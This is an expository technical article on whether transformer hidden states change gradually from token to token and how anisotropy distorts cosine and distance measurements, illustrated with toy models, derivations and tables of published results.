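# Whether contextual embeddings change smoothly from token to token, and what their differences can show

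## Hidden states, differences and the two claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts the next word or, in some versions, missing words. The network represents the text as vectors (ordered lists of numbers), one for each small piece of text at each stage of the computation. Researchers call these vectors hidden states, or contextual embeddings. They have made two broad claims about hidden states, first that they concentrate in a few shared directions whatever the text, and second that they change gradually along a text, so that neighbours resemble each other. Both claims bear on the simple technique of subtracting the hidden state at one position from the hidden state at the next and treating the result as a record of what the new word changed.

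### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a starting vector for every token in its vocabulary and places that vector at the token's position, together with information about where that position is in the text. The vector has 768 coordinates in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a later model from Meta.

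The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. The equations in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on tracing computations inside language models, divide each layer into two steps. An attention step reads the vectors at positions 1 to t and adds what it gathers to the vector at position t. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then takes the new vector at position t alone, computes something further from it, and adds that as well:

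state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector at each position is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is commonly called the residual stream, the term used in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers. The hidden state h_t is the value of the sum at position t after a chosen layer.

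Models differ in which positions the attention step can use. GPT-2 is unidirectional, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and h_5 stays the same no matter what follows the fifth token. BERT is bidirectional, so every position attends to all the others, and adding text can change h_5. Ethayarajh (2019) compared models of both kinds in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*

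The addition runs from layer to layer, not from token to token. The state at position t+1 starts from its own token's vector and takes in content from position t only through attention. So the architecture does not require h_{t+1} to be close to h_t. If they are close, either the model has learned to carry content forward, or both vectors contain a component common to nearly all hidden states.

### Comparing two vectors

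Suppose two hidden states have only two coordinates each, a = (10, 1) and b = (10, −1). Their dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, 10 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = 99. Dot products grow with the lengths of the vectors, so researchers often divide by both lengths, which gives the cosine similarity. Each length is √(10² + 1²) = √101, so the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

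The mean of a and b is (10, 0). A coordinate's variance is its average squared distance from its mean, which is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The difference vector b − a is (0, −2).

All of the similarity in this example comes from the shared 10. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine falls from 0.98 to −1. The difference vector also lacks the 10, because subtracting one state from another cancels whatever they have in common.

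### Two claims and one symptom

The claim about shared directions is called anisotropy. In an isotropic set of vectors, the directions are spread evenly, and the average cosine between two randomly chosen vectors is 0. Ethayarajh measured averages well above 0 in nearly every layer of the models he studied. Anisotropy is a property of all the hidden states in a layer, across all texts. It does not depend on their order, so shuffling the states within each text after the model has computed them would leave it unchanged.

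Gradual change, by contrast, depends entirely on token order. The intuition is that a text's topic, language and speaker usually stay the same for many tokens, while other things change at each one. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each hidden state into slowly changing content that the context predicts and quickly changing content that the current token adds. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same intuition to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a few active components, called features. It trains them with an objective that favors similar values at adjacent tokens for one group of features.

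Other work gives some reason for doubt. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features that stand for concepts commonly switch on at scattered positions in a text instead of rising and falling smoothly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares nearby paths that models follow while reasoning step by step, and reports strong, rapid fluctuations when it takes hidden states one token at a time. It attributes this to a single hidden state mostly encoding information local to its own token.

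A high cosine between neighbours is not enough to show whether either claim is true, because each claim alone would produce one. Imagine two models with two-coordinate hidden states, Coin and Arrow. In Coin, every state is (10, 1) or (10, −1), chosen by a coin toss. Neighbours have a cosine of 1 when the tosses agree and 0.98 when they differ, for an average of 0.99. In Arrow, the state is an arrow of length 1 that starts each text at a random angle and turns by 12 degrees at every token, so neighbours have a cosine of cos 12°, or 0.98.

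Coin and Arrow look much the same when only neighbouring states are compared. But nothing in Coin changes gradually, because each toss is independent of the one before, and Arrow has no shared direction, because it completes a circle every 30 tokens and its mean is zero. The two can be distinguished by comparing states from unrelated texts, which have an average cosine of 0.99 in Coin and 0 in Arrow.

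Ethayarajh makes the same point about a single word in different contexts. The word's vectors can have an average cosine of 0.95 and still be less alike than those of random words, if random words in that layer average 0.99. He therefore subtracts the random-pair average from every measurement. After that correction, words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were about as similar as words drawn at random. This is more a reason to be cautious about raw cosines than a refutation of gradual change, because he compared each word with the average of its sentence, not with its neighbour.

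### What "smooth" can mean

In mathematics, a smooth function has derivatives, and a derivative is the limit of the function's rate of change as the step in the input shrinks toward zero. Token positions are whole numbers, so there is no position 3.5, and the derivative of a hidden state with respect to position does not exist.

A transformer does compute a smooth function in another sense, in that a tiny change to its input vectors produces a small change in its output. But moving to the next token makes a larger change, such as replacing the starting vector for "the" with the one for "volcano". *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) extends the transformer to inputs that vary continuously in time, and argues that models such as Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral implicitly represent sentences as continuous-time functions. Even if this is right, the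 states at two actual tokens may be close together or far apart, because a continuous curve can pass through points any distance apart.

Three weaker readings of "smooth" survive, and experiments can test each of them.

The small-steps claim is that the length of the difference vector, ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖, is small compared with the distance between random pairs of states from the same layer. Barenholtz (2026) calls this length "displacement" in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*.

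Fading similarity means that states resemble each other less as the lag between them (the number of positions separating them) grows. The usual measure is the autocorrelation, ρ(lag). To compute it, one subtracts the mean over many texts, rescales the states so that ρ(0) = 1, and averages the dot products of states a given lag apart. Lubana and colleagues compute autocorrelations at many positions and lags, which shows whether the pattern changes as a text goes on.

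Smoothness can mean kept direction, where each step points roughly the same way as the steps before it. This reading matters to the temporal straightening hypothesis, which is that models straighten their internal paths so that they can predict by extrapolation. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence for this hypothesis.

A third imaginary model, called Topic, shows why small steps and fading similarity need separate tests. Every state is (3, 1) or (3, −1) in a text about law, and (−3, 1) or (−3, −1) in a text about cookery. The two kinds of text are equally common, and a coin toss again decides the second coordinate.

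| | Coin | Arrow | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, neighbours | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Average cosine, random pairs from all texts | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical step length (root mean square) | 1.41 | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Typical distance, random pairs from all texts | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| ρ(1) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| ρ(5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Cosine of successive steps that are not zero | −1 | 0.98 | −1 |

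Topic passes the test of small steps because neighbours lie much closer together than random pairs from all texts. But its states do not drift gradually, since a state resembles the one fifty positions later as much as it resembles the next one. Random pairs from the same text would have shown this, because they are 1.41 apart, exactly like neighbours. A test that uses random pairs from the same text can therefore detect gradual change, while one that uses pairs from all texts may only detect something constant within each text.

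Keeping direction is an even stronger requirement, because a state that wandered by small steps in random directions would pass the other two tests and fail this one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and Barenholtz puts their expected absolute cosine at about 0.029 for 768 coordinates. His measure fits a straight line to the states of the preceding few words and takes the absolute cosine between that line and a later step. Because the absolute value discards the sign, a full reversal scores as high as a perfect continuation, so Coin's back-and-forth would look like a path that keeps its direction.

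### Differences between positions, layers and contexts

The words "trajectory" and "difference" also have other uses in this literature. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, define two kinds of step side by side for Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba. One runs from word to word within a layer, h_{t+1} − h_t. The other runs from layer to layer at a single word. At the last word of a sentence the word-to-word measure of turning already depends on the first word of the next sentence, while the layer-to-layer measure involves no other position's state. (Their unit is the word, so they average the states of a word's tokens. Barenholtz keeps only the last token's state, and the two choices could give different step lengths for the same text.)

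Several studies follow only the path through the layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) follows Llama 3.1 8B from layer to layer and describes paths that curve at first, then straighten and take longer jumps. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) averages the states at all positions just before a given vocabulary token and tracks that average through the layers. Each layer adds an increment to the old state, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes that this resembles one step of Euler's method, a standard way of solving differential equations numerically. Continuity is therefore partly built in across layers but not across positions, so a smooth path through the layers is not evidence of a smooth path through the text.

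Another approach is to keep the token fixed and change its context. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, feed a sentence to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, one word at a time and recompute the same token's vector after each addition. This requires a bidirectional model, because in GPT-2 later words don't change an earlier token's vector. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) places the same continuation after two different prompts and subtracts the hidden states at matching positions. Since the current token is the same in both cases, the difference comes from the prompts. The difference between adjacent positions doesn't isolate the effect of context in this way, because the token changes too.

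### Why researchers subtract

If h_{t−1} represents the text up to one token and h_t represents the text up to the next, then h_t − h_{t−1} should isolate what the latest token changed. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) describes the difference between two positions as a "context-aware representation of the added information". In its example, the token "France" shifts the path towards "Paris" after "The capital of" and towards "French" after "The language of". The vector of "France" in isolation would not capture this contrast.

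Some uses need only the length of the difference. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which positions in a transcript were worth having another model explain in words. They were looking for signs of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the input) and of concealment. One of their thirteen signals was the distance between the final-layer states at adjacent positions. Larger distances went with relevant explanations in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and model, so the length carries some information. But it may not be worth computing for this purpose, because a ranking based only on the layout of the chat beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14. Torrielli and colleagues also tried measuring the distance at an earlier layer without the few coordinates that are much larger than the rest,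 because those could dominate the result.

The hope assumes that h_{t−1} summarizes the text so far and that h_t inherits and updates this summary. If *Chaos in reason* is right that a hidden state mostly describes its own token, then h_t − h_{t−1} contains the new token's content minus the previous token's.

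## How strongly hidden states share directions, and why

Besides content about their own tokens, h_t and h_{t−1} may share a large component with every other state in the same layer. Its size varies greatly between models, and researchers disagree about its origin. The origin matters because subtracting one state from the other removes the component only if it is the same at both positions.

### The average cosine of random pairs

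Ethayarajh measured anisotropy using the average cosine between random pairs of states. If the two states in each pair are independent, their expected cosine equals the squared length of the mean state, computed after scaling every state to length 1. It is 1 when all the states point in the same direction and 0 when the scaled states cancel out.

The average cosine doesn't detect concentration when opposite directions cancel out. For example, states that point equally often in two opposite directions have an average cosine of 0, even though they all lie on one line. The average also doesn't reflect the lengths of the states or show which coordinates produce the similarity.

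It is also hard to say what counts as a high cosine, because the answer depends on the number of coordinates, d. In an isotropic set, the cosines between pairs of vectors scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for 768 coordinates and 0.011 for 8,192. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, suggest that measures for larger models should account for this narrower spread.

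Ethayarajh compared BERT, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. He ran them on sentences from semantic similarity tasks held from 2012 to 2016, and estimated the average cosine in each layer from 1,000 sampled word representations. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to become more anisotropic in higher layers, although BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than the one before it. The only isotropic layer in the three models was ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from a word's letters without any context. He concluded that high anisotropy is inherent in contextualization, or at least a by-product of it, though later work has qualified this conclusion.

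### A few coordinates account for most of it

A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it is possible to work out how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all in versions with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. For two states u and v, the contribution of coordinate i is

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the 768 contributions add up to the cosine. They averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs from a Wikipedia sample of 85,000 tokens. If all coordinates mattered equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. The table shows some of the most anisotropic layers, with two older models that give each word a fixed vector for comparison.

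| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest contributor | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

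After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the average cosine, it was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They conclude that anisotropy is not a global property of the space. This fairly describes where most of the cosine comes from, though 0.25 is still well above the 0 of an isotropic set.

A dominant coordinate might have nearly the same value at every token. In that case it would add about the same amount to every cosine, and the differences between one cosine and another would still reflect the remaining 767 coordinates. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel correlated the cosines of the same pairs before and after removing the top coordinate. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines without it explained only 4.6% of the variance in the full cosines, and in XLNet's last layer 2.8%. Which tokens counted as similar in those layers therefore depended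 almost entirely on one coordinate. In GPT-2's last layer the figure was 82%, and it fell to 23% when they removed a few more. (The paper prints identical figures for removing three and five coordinates in all four transformers. This may be a copying error, so the exact number is uncertain.)

Distances behave similarly, which matters for step lengths. In GPT-2's layer 9, distances computed without the most variable coordinate still explained 99% of the variance in the original distances, but distances computed without a few more coordinates explained only 0.2%. This would be expected if several coordinates take extreme values at the same tokens, because any one of them is enough to place those tokens far from the others.

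The remedy that worked best was standardizing, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity on 4,577 pairs of words, after averaging each word's states over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardizing brought the cosines closer to the human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. The late layers had matched the ratings poorly before standardizing, but afterward they did about as well as the middle ones. Because the states were averaged, these results are evidence about how states represent word meanings, but they don't show how well standardized states track a text from one position to the next.

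Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, the dominant coordinates have very high variance as well as large means, and subtracting the mean does not change the variance.

### A large mean, a few variable coordinates, or few dimensions

The word "anisotropy" thus covers conditions that need different treatment. Three imaginary models, whose hidden states have four coordinates, illustrate the differences. In Offset, every state is (10, 0, 0, 0) with 1 added to or subtracted from each coordinate by coin toss. In Spread, every state is (±10, ±1, ±1, ±1), with random signs. Flat has only four states, (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 2) and their negatives, all equally common.

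One common measure of effective dimension is the number of principal components needed to cover a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. The first principal component is the direction along which the states vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

| | Offset | Spread | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random pairs | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
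| Length of the mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest share of variance in one coordinate | 25% | 97% | 25% |
| Components covering 90% of the variance | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The same count after standardizing | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The random-pair cosine detects only Offset. In Spread, each pair's cosine is close to 0.97 or −0.97, so the average is 0. In Flat, no coordinate stands out, and standardizing doesn't help because the first two coordinates are always equal and so are the last two. Subtracting one state from another removes the 10 in Offset, but in Spread it leaves 0 or ±20 in the first coordinate.

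A real coordinate can have a large mean and also vary widely across tokens. Coordinate 667 in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were 180 at every token, the average cosine between hidden states would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, so the coordinate must vary a good deal.

The length of the mean vector can mislead unless it is compared with the length of the individual vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the vectors that six models assign to tokens before the first layer. The mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a length of 21.99, against 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B, and Shravan describes GPT-OSS as about 60 times more anisotropic. Yet its average cosine was only 0.05, lower than Llama's 0.13. Together, the two figures for GPT-OSS imply that its vectors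 are roughly 100 long, so a mean of 22 is relatively short.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) examines the vectors that single layers of a Llama model add to the running sum, and these vectors have a low effective dimension. Over 4,096 tokens, one layer's additions are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between the additions of adjacent layers at different tokens averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The standard deviation would be 0.016 if the additions used all dimensions evenly, so the concentration widens the spread of the cosines but leaves their average near zero. The full hidden states, which these figures don't measure, could have a different effective dimension.

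### Rare tokens in output training

Godey and colleagues attribute one explanation for the common mean to Gao and colleagues (2019), who argued that rare and unused tokens push all representations away from the origin in one direction during training.

The argument depends on how a language model predicts. The model scores each token w in its vocabulary by the dot product of the final hidden state h with an output vector e_w. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

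p_w = exp(h · e_w) / Σ_v exp(h · e_v)

Training reduces −log p for the token that actually came next. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the output vectors in two ways:

- the vector of the token that came next moves by +η(1 − p_w)h
- the vector of every other token moves by −ηp_w h

These steps pull a common token's vector towards some states and push it away from others. A rare token almost never comes next, so nearly all of its vector's steps are pushes. Each state h is the sum of the shared mean m and a remainder r that averages zero. Over many steps, the r parts of the pushes roughly cancel and the m parts add up, so the vectors of all the rare tokens move in the direction −m.

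Once thousands of rare tokens lie in the direction −m, a larger component of the states along +m lowers the probability of all of them, which usually reduces the loss. Training therefore tends to push the states toward +m. Even a small mean at the start of training could grow in this way.

*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports the first half of this account. It identifies a specific part of the gradient for rare tokens as the key cause of anisotropy among all token embeddings. Suppressing that part during training improved results in language modeling and translation. These findings concern token embeddings rather than hidden states. According to Godey and colleagues, Biś and colleagues (2021) connected the two by showing that hidden states drift together in one direction, and that subtracting their average leaves them almost perfectly isotropic.

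The drift could reach lower layers in two ways. First, many models use the same table for starting vectors and output vectors, so the drift enters the running sum at the start. Second, *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) predicts that anisotropy at the output will spread to lower layers to some extent, because a transformer's computation is mostly additive.

On this account, part of the contribution is the same fixed vector at every position. Another part depends on how rare the token is, and it would jump whenever a rare word follows a common one, because nothing in the mechanism makes it change gradually.

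### Self-attention itself

Rare tokens don't seem to fully explain anisotropy, because it also appears in models that work with single characters or bytes, which have no long tail of rare subwords. Godey and colleagues computed average cosines on Wikipedia text for several such models, including CANINE and ByT5. All were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that read and predict only characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the others.

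They also tested speech and image models. Every layer of every speech transformer they tried had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Results for image models were mixed. Most networks that use convolutions, an older technique that combines neighboring parts of an image, were isotropic, but so was the transformer MiT. Another transformer, ViT, had low averages in all its layers.

They propose that the cause is in the attention step. The layer uses the hidden states to compute a query vector q_i for each position i and a key vector k_j for each position j. The score q_i · k_j, divided by a constant, measures how relevant position j is to position i. A softmax, the same function that produced the probabilities p_w above, then turns the scores for position i into weights that sum to 1. Attention is sharp when most of the weight falls on a few positions.

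To see the effect of a common mean, Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all the inputs of a single transformer block with random starting weights. As they lengthened the vector, the attention scores moved away from zero and the attention weights became sharper. The block's outputs were slightly more similar to each other than its inputs, whatever the vector's length.

Godey and colleagues then examined copies of a BERT-type model saved at different stages of training. The average query and key of each attention head drifted until they pointed in similar or opposite directions, while attention became sharper overall. They suggest that training favors sharp attention, and that the drift is a convenient way to produce it.

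There is a gap in this reasoning, which appears when the score is split in two:

q_i · k_j = q_i · k̄ + q_i · (k_j − k̄)

Here k̄ is the average key. The term q_i · k̄ is the same for every j, and adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Alignment between the average query and the average key therefore cannot sharpen attention by itself. The sharpening must come from the second term, which grows when the queries share a large component along a direction in which the keys differ. Godey and colleagues observed the sharpening directly, but the growing product of the two averages does not explain it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

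Self-attention also doesn't always make hidden states anisotropic, since MiT uses it and is isotropic. Anisotropy can occur without self-attention, as it does in ELMo. Mamba, a more recent model, replaces attention with a running internal state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) averaged Mamba's token outputs over each of ten unrelated sentences and found a mean cosine of 0.453 between the averages. This is far from 0, though ten sentences are a small sample.

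Attention could make hidden states similar in a simpler way, because the vector it adds is a weighted average. Averaging cancels differences between positions and keeps what they have in common. This would fit the slightly higher similarity at the untrained block's output.

Whether attention's contribution is constant depends on where the weight goes. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over positions 1 to t, where the vectors it averages are v_1 to v_t. Its output a_t is then their mean, and the next output differs from it by

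a_{t+1} − a_t = (v_{t+1} − a_t) / (t + 1)

If a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far, its contribution at the hundredth token moves about 1% of the distance to the new token's vector. This contribution would change quickly at the start of a text and very slowly later on, and it would differ between texts. A head that always attends to the first token would add the same vector throughout a text, and a head that attends sharply to different places would add something new at each position. Evenly spread attention may therefore produce real gradual change within a text, along with similarity between texts.

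### Extreme activations at the first token

Some of the largest coordinate values occur at particular positions. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the most variable coordinate of each layer and often found two separate clumps of values, one of which came from a single kind of token, usually the full stop or the first token in the input. In layers 2 to 11, the average cosine between first tokens from different inputs was above 0.99 in both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For tokens in other positions, the averages were 0.623 and 0.564, respectively.

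In GPT-2 the first position can attend only to itself, so its state depends only on its own token. An average above 0.99 means that even which token it is hardly affects the state's direction. The same coordinate also tended to be extreme from one layer to the next, because each layer adds to the running sum instead of replacing it.

The cause is less clear. Attention weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier position is useful. Every later position can attend to the first, so the first would be a convenient place to put unused weight, and an extreme activation could make it easy to identify. This can't fully explain the pattern in RoBERTa, where every position can attend to every other.

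The contribution of these activations is huge at one position and small or absent at the rest. In inputs of 128 tokens, only about one random pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens, so the contribution has little direct effect on the random-pair cosine. But it can distort the statistics that researchers use to correct for anisotropy.

For example, suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 at the others, while the remaining 767 coordinates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The extreme coordinate has a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 88. Subtracting the mean changes its value to −7.8 at the other 127 positions, which raises the average cosine between them from about 0 to about 0.07. Standardizing shrinks the −7.8 to −0.09, which removes most of this effect, but it would also shrink any real variation in this coordinate at ordinary positions. Leaving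 out the first position before computing the mean and standard deviation seems safer. Even then, the difference between the first and second states would be almost entirely the drop from 1,000 to 0.

### Measurements on recent models

The 2025 and 2026 measurements do not support a single figure for transformers in general. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) repeats Ethayarajh's measurement on five families of multilingual models. It reports mid-depth averages that peak above 0.85 in every model, with the lowest peak, 0.86, in BLOOM-560M. XGLM-4.5B is a partial exception because its average falls to 0.57 somewhere in the middle of the network.

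Code models give similar results. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the lowest average for any layer was 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder.

Other results are much lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts. The average cosine was around 0.2 for a Llama model and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 for a Pythia model, with little change from layer to layer. By contrast, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average in Llama models rises sharply in the second layer and then falls. It also predicted that letting Llama models attend in both directions would reduce anisotropy, but similarity rose in every layer of Sheared-Llama-1.3B.

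The high figure for Pythia seems to conflict with the main counterexample to the claim that anisotropy is inevitable. *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. These models use ordinary self-attention, so if the finding holds, neither self-attention nor the standard training task makes anisotropy unavoidable. The two results may be compatible, because the paper's claim covers only the large models, and the last state of a prompt is a narrower sample than all of its tokens. Still, isotropy in Pythia may depend on model size or on which states are measured.

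The average cosine can differ greatly depending on whether a study compares single tokens or whole texts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family. A figure for whole questions cannot be used as a figure for tokens, especially if a study averages over the tokens of each text. Suppose each token's state is a common mean plus independent noise of the same length, so that two tokens have an average cosine of 0.5. Averaging 20 tokens per text shrinks the noise and raises the cosine between two texts to about 0.95, although the token states are the same.

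Starting vectors are easy to confuse with hidden states. Shravan measured only the tables of starting vectors in six models, some of them far larger than those above, up to the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3-Base. The average cosines ranged from 0.01 for DeepSeek to 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six. Low values in these tables are weak evidence about later layers, where information from the context has been added to the vectors.

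Sentence-embedding models are trained further to produce one vector per text for search and comparison. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found an average similarity of about 0.8 between the token embeddings of one such model, Sentence-T5 base. The further training rewards useful similarities between texts, so this finding doesn't carry over to an ordinary language model.

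### Whether anisotropy does harm

There are two separate questions here, one about how well the model works and the other about how well researchers can measure it.

The evidence that anisotropy harms the model is weak. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT, and dominant coordinates often mattered more than ordinary ones, so it isn't safe to discard them in every model.

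A drift shared by all the output vectors does not affect predictions, because adding the same vector a to every e_w changes every score by h · a and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the gap between the vectors of rare and common tokens affects predictions, and a gap that lowers the probability of rare tokens may be useful.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* argues that embeddings cannot be optimal for both isotropy and clustering. If so, training a model to separate classes would favor anisotropy. The argument concerns idealized optima, and the paper grants that encouraging isotropy might still be a reasonable way to keep a model from fitting one classification too closely. Godey and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 suggesting that anisotropy may not hurt representation quality, and they think it may help by allowing sharp attention.

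However, they also cite work in which removing anisotropy made it easier to distinguish a word's senses or match sentences across languages. These results, along with the gains Timkey and van Schijndel got from standardizing, are good evidence that raw cosines are a poor measure of similarity. They are weaker evidence that anisotropy harms the model itself, because if correcting the vectors after training recovers the information, the model had already encoded it.

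Shared directions distort cosine similarity, which is easiest to see when comparing models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* estimates the average cosine μ between unrelated questions for each model and layer, subtracts it from the raw cosine, and divides the result by 1 − μ. This correction turns a raw cosine of 0.95 into 0.50 in a model where unrelated texts average 0.90, and into 0.94 in a model where they average 0.20.

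## How much a hidden state resembles its neighbours

The correction for the average cosine of unrelated texts also works for neighbouring tokens. It shows that a high cosine between them may have little to do with their being next to each other.

### What a raw cosine contains

Write each hidden state as h_t = m + u_t, where m is the common mean and u_t is the part that varies. The varying part averages zero and has an average squared length of s². By the definition of autocorrelation, the dot product of two varying parts k positions apart averages s²ρ(k). The dot product of the full states is

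h_t · h_{t+k} = ‖m‖² + m · u_t + m · u_{t+k} + u_t · u_{t+k}

The two middle terms average zero, which leaves ‖m‖² + s²ρ(k). The average squared length of a state is ‖m‖² + s². If lengths don't vary much, the average cosine is roughly the ratio of the two:

cosine at lag k ≈ (‖m‖² + s²ρ(k)) / (‖m‖² + s²)

States from unrelated texts have a correlation of 0, so their cosine is A = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²). Substituting A shortens the formula to A + (1 − A)ρ(k).

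Suppose ‖m‖² = 9s² and ρ(1) = 0.3. Random pairs then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.90, and neighbours have one of 9.3/10 = 0.93. Someone who saw only the 0.93 might conclude that the state barely changes from one token to the next, even though the autocorrelation is only 0.3.

Distances are less misleading because the common mean cancels. The average squared distance is 2s²(1 − ρ(k)) between states k positions apart and 2s² between random pairs.

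| ρ(1) | Cosine of neighbours when random pairs average 0.90 | Distance between neighbours as a share of the random-pair distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.10 |

So hidden states change in small steps only if their autocorrelation is high. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, the step to the next token is 84% as long as a step to a random state, and the autocorrelation has to reach 0.75 before it is half as long.

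Calculating an autocorrelation from a cosine requires an accurate value of A. If random pairs in the example averaged 0.91 instead of 0.90, the same cosine of 0.93 between neighbours would imply an autocorrelation of 0.22. In a layer where random pairs average 0.99, an error of only 0.001 in A would have about the same effect.

### Words in the same sentence

Ethayarajh tested whether words from one sentence resemble each other more than random words do. For each of 500 sentences, he averaged the cosines between each word's vector and the mean of the sentence's word vectors, then subtracted the average cosine between random pairs of words.

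In ELMo the corrected score rose in higher layers. In BERT it mostly fell, but words in the same sentence were still more alike than random words. Both models scored above 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2 the score was close to 0 in most layers and highest in the input layer, where attention has not yet mixed in any context. He concluded that a model can make its word vectors highly specific to their context without making words in the same sentence more alike than random words.

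However, the two quantities in this subtraction aren't comparable. Every word is part of its own sentence average, so it resembles that average even when the words have nothing to do with each other. If a sentence has n words that are no more alike than random ones, the average has a squared length of ‖m‖² + s²/n, and its cosine with a typical word is about

√(A + (1 − A)/n)

One of Ethayarajh's example sentences has ten words. For ten unrelated words, the null value of his score (its value when the effect is absent) would be as follows.

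| Average cosine of random pairs | Cosine with the sentence average | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A score a little above 0.20 in BERT or ELMo could therefore come from unrelated words. A change in the score between layers is also ambiguous, because the null value falls as random pairs become more alike.

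GPT-2's result is stranger. Random pairs in its layers 2 to 8 average about 0.6, so even unrelated words should score about 0.20, not 0. Taken at face value, a score of 0 would mean that words in the same sentence are less alike than random words.

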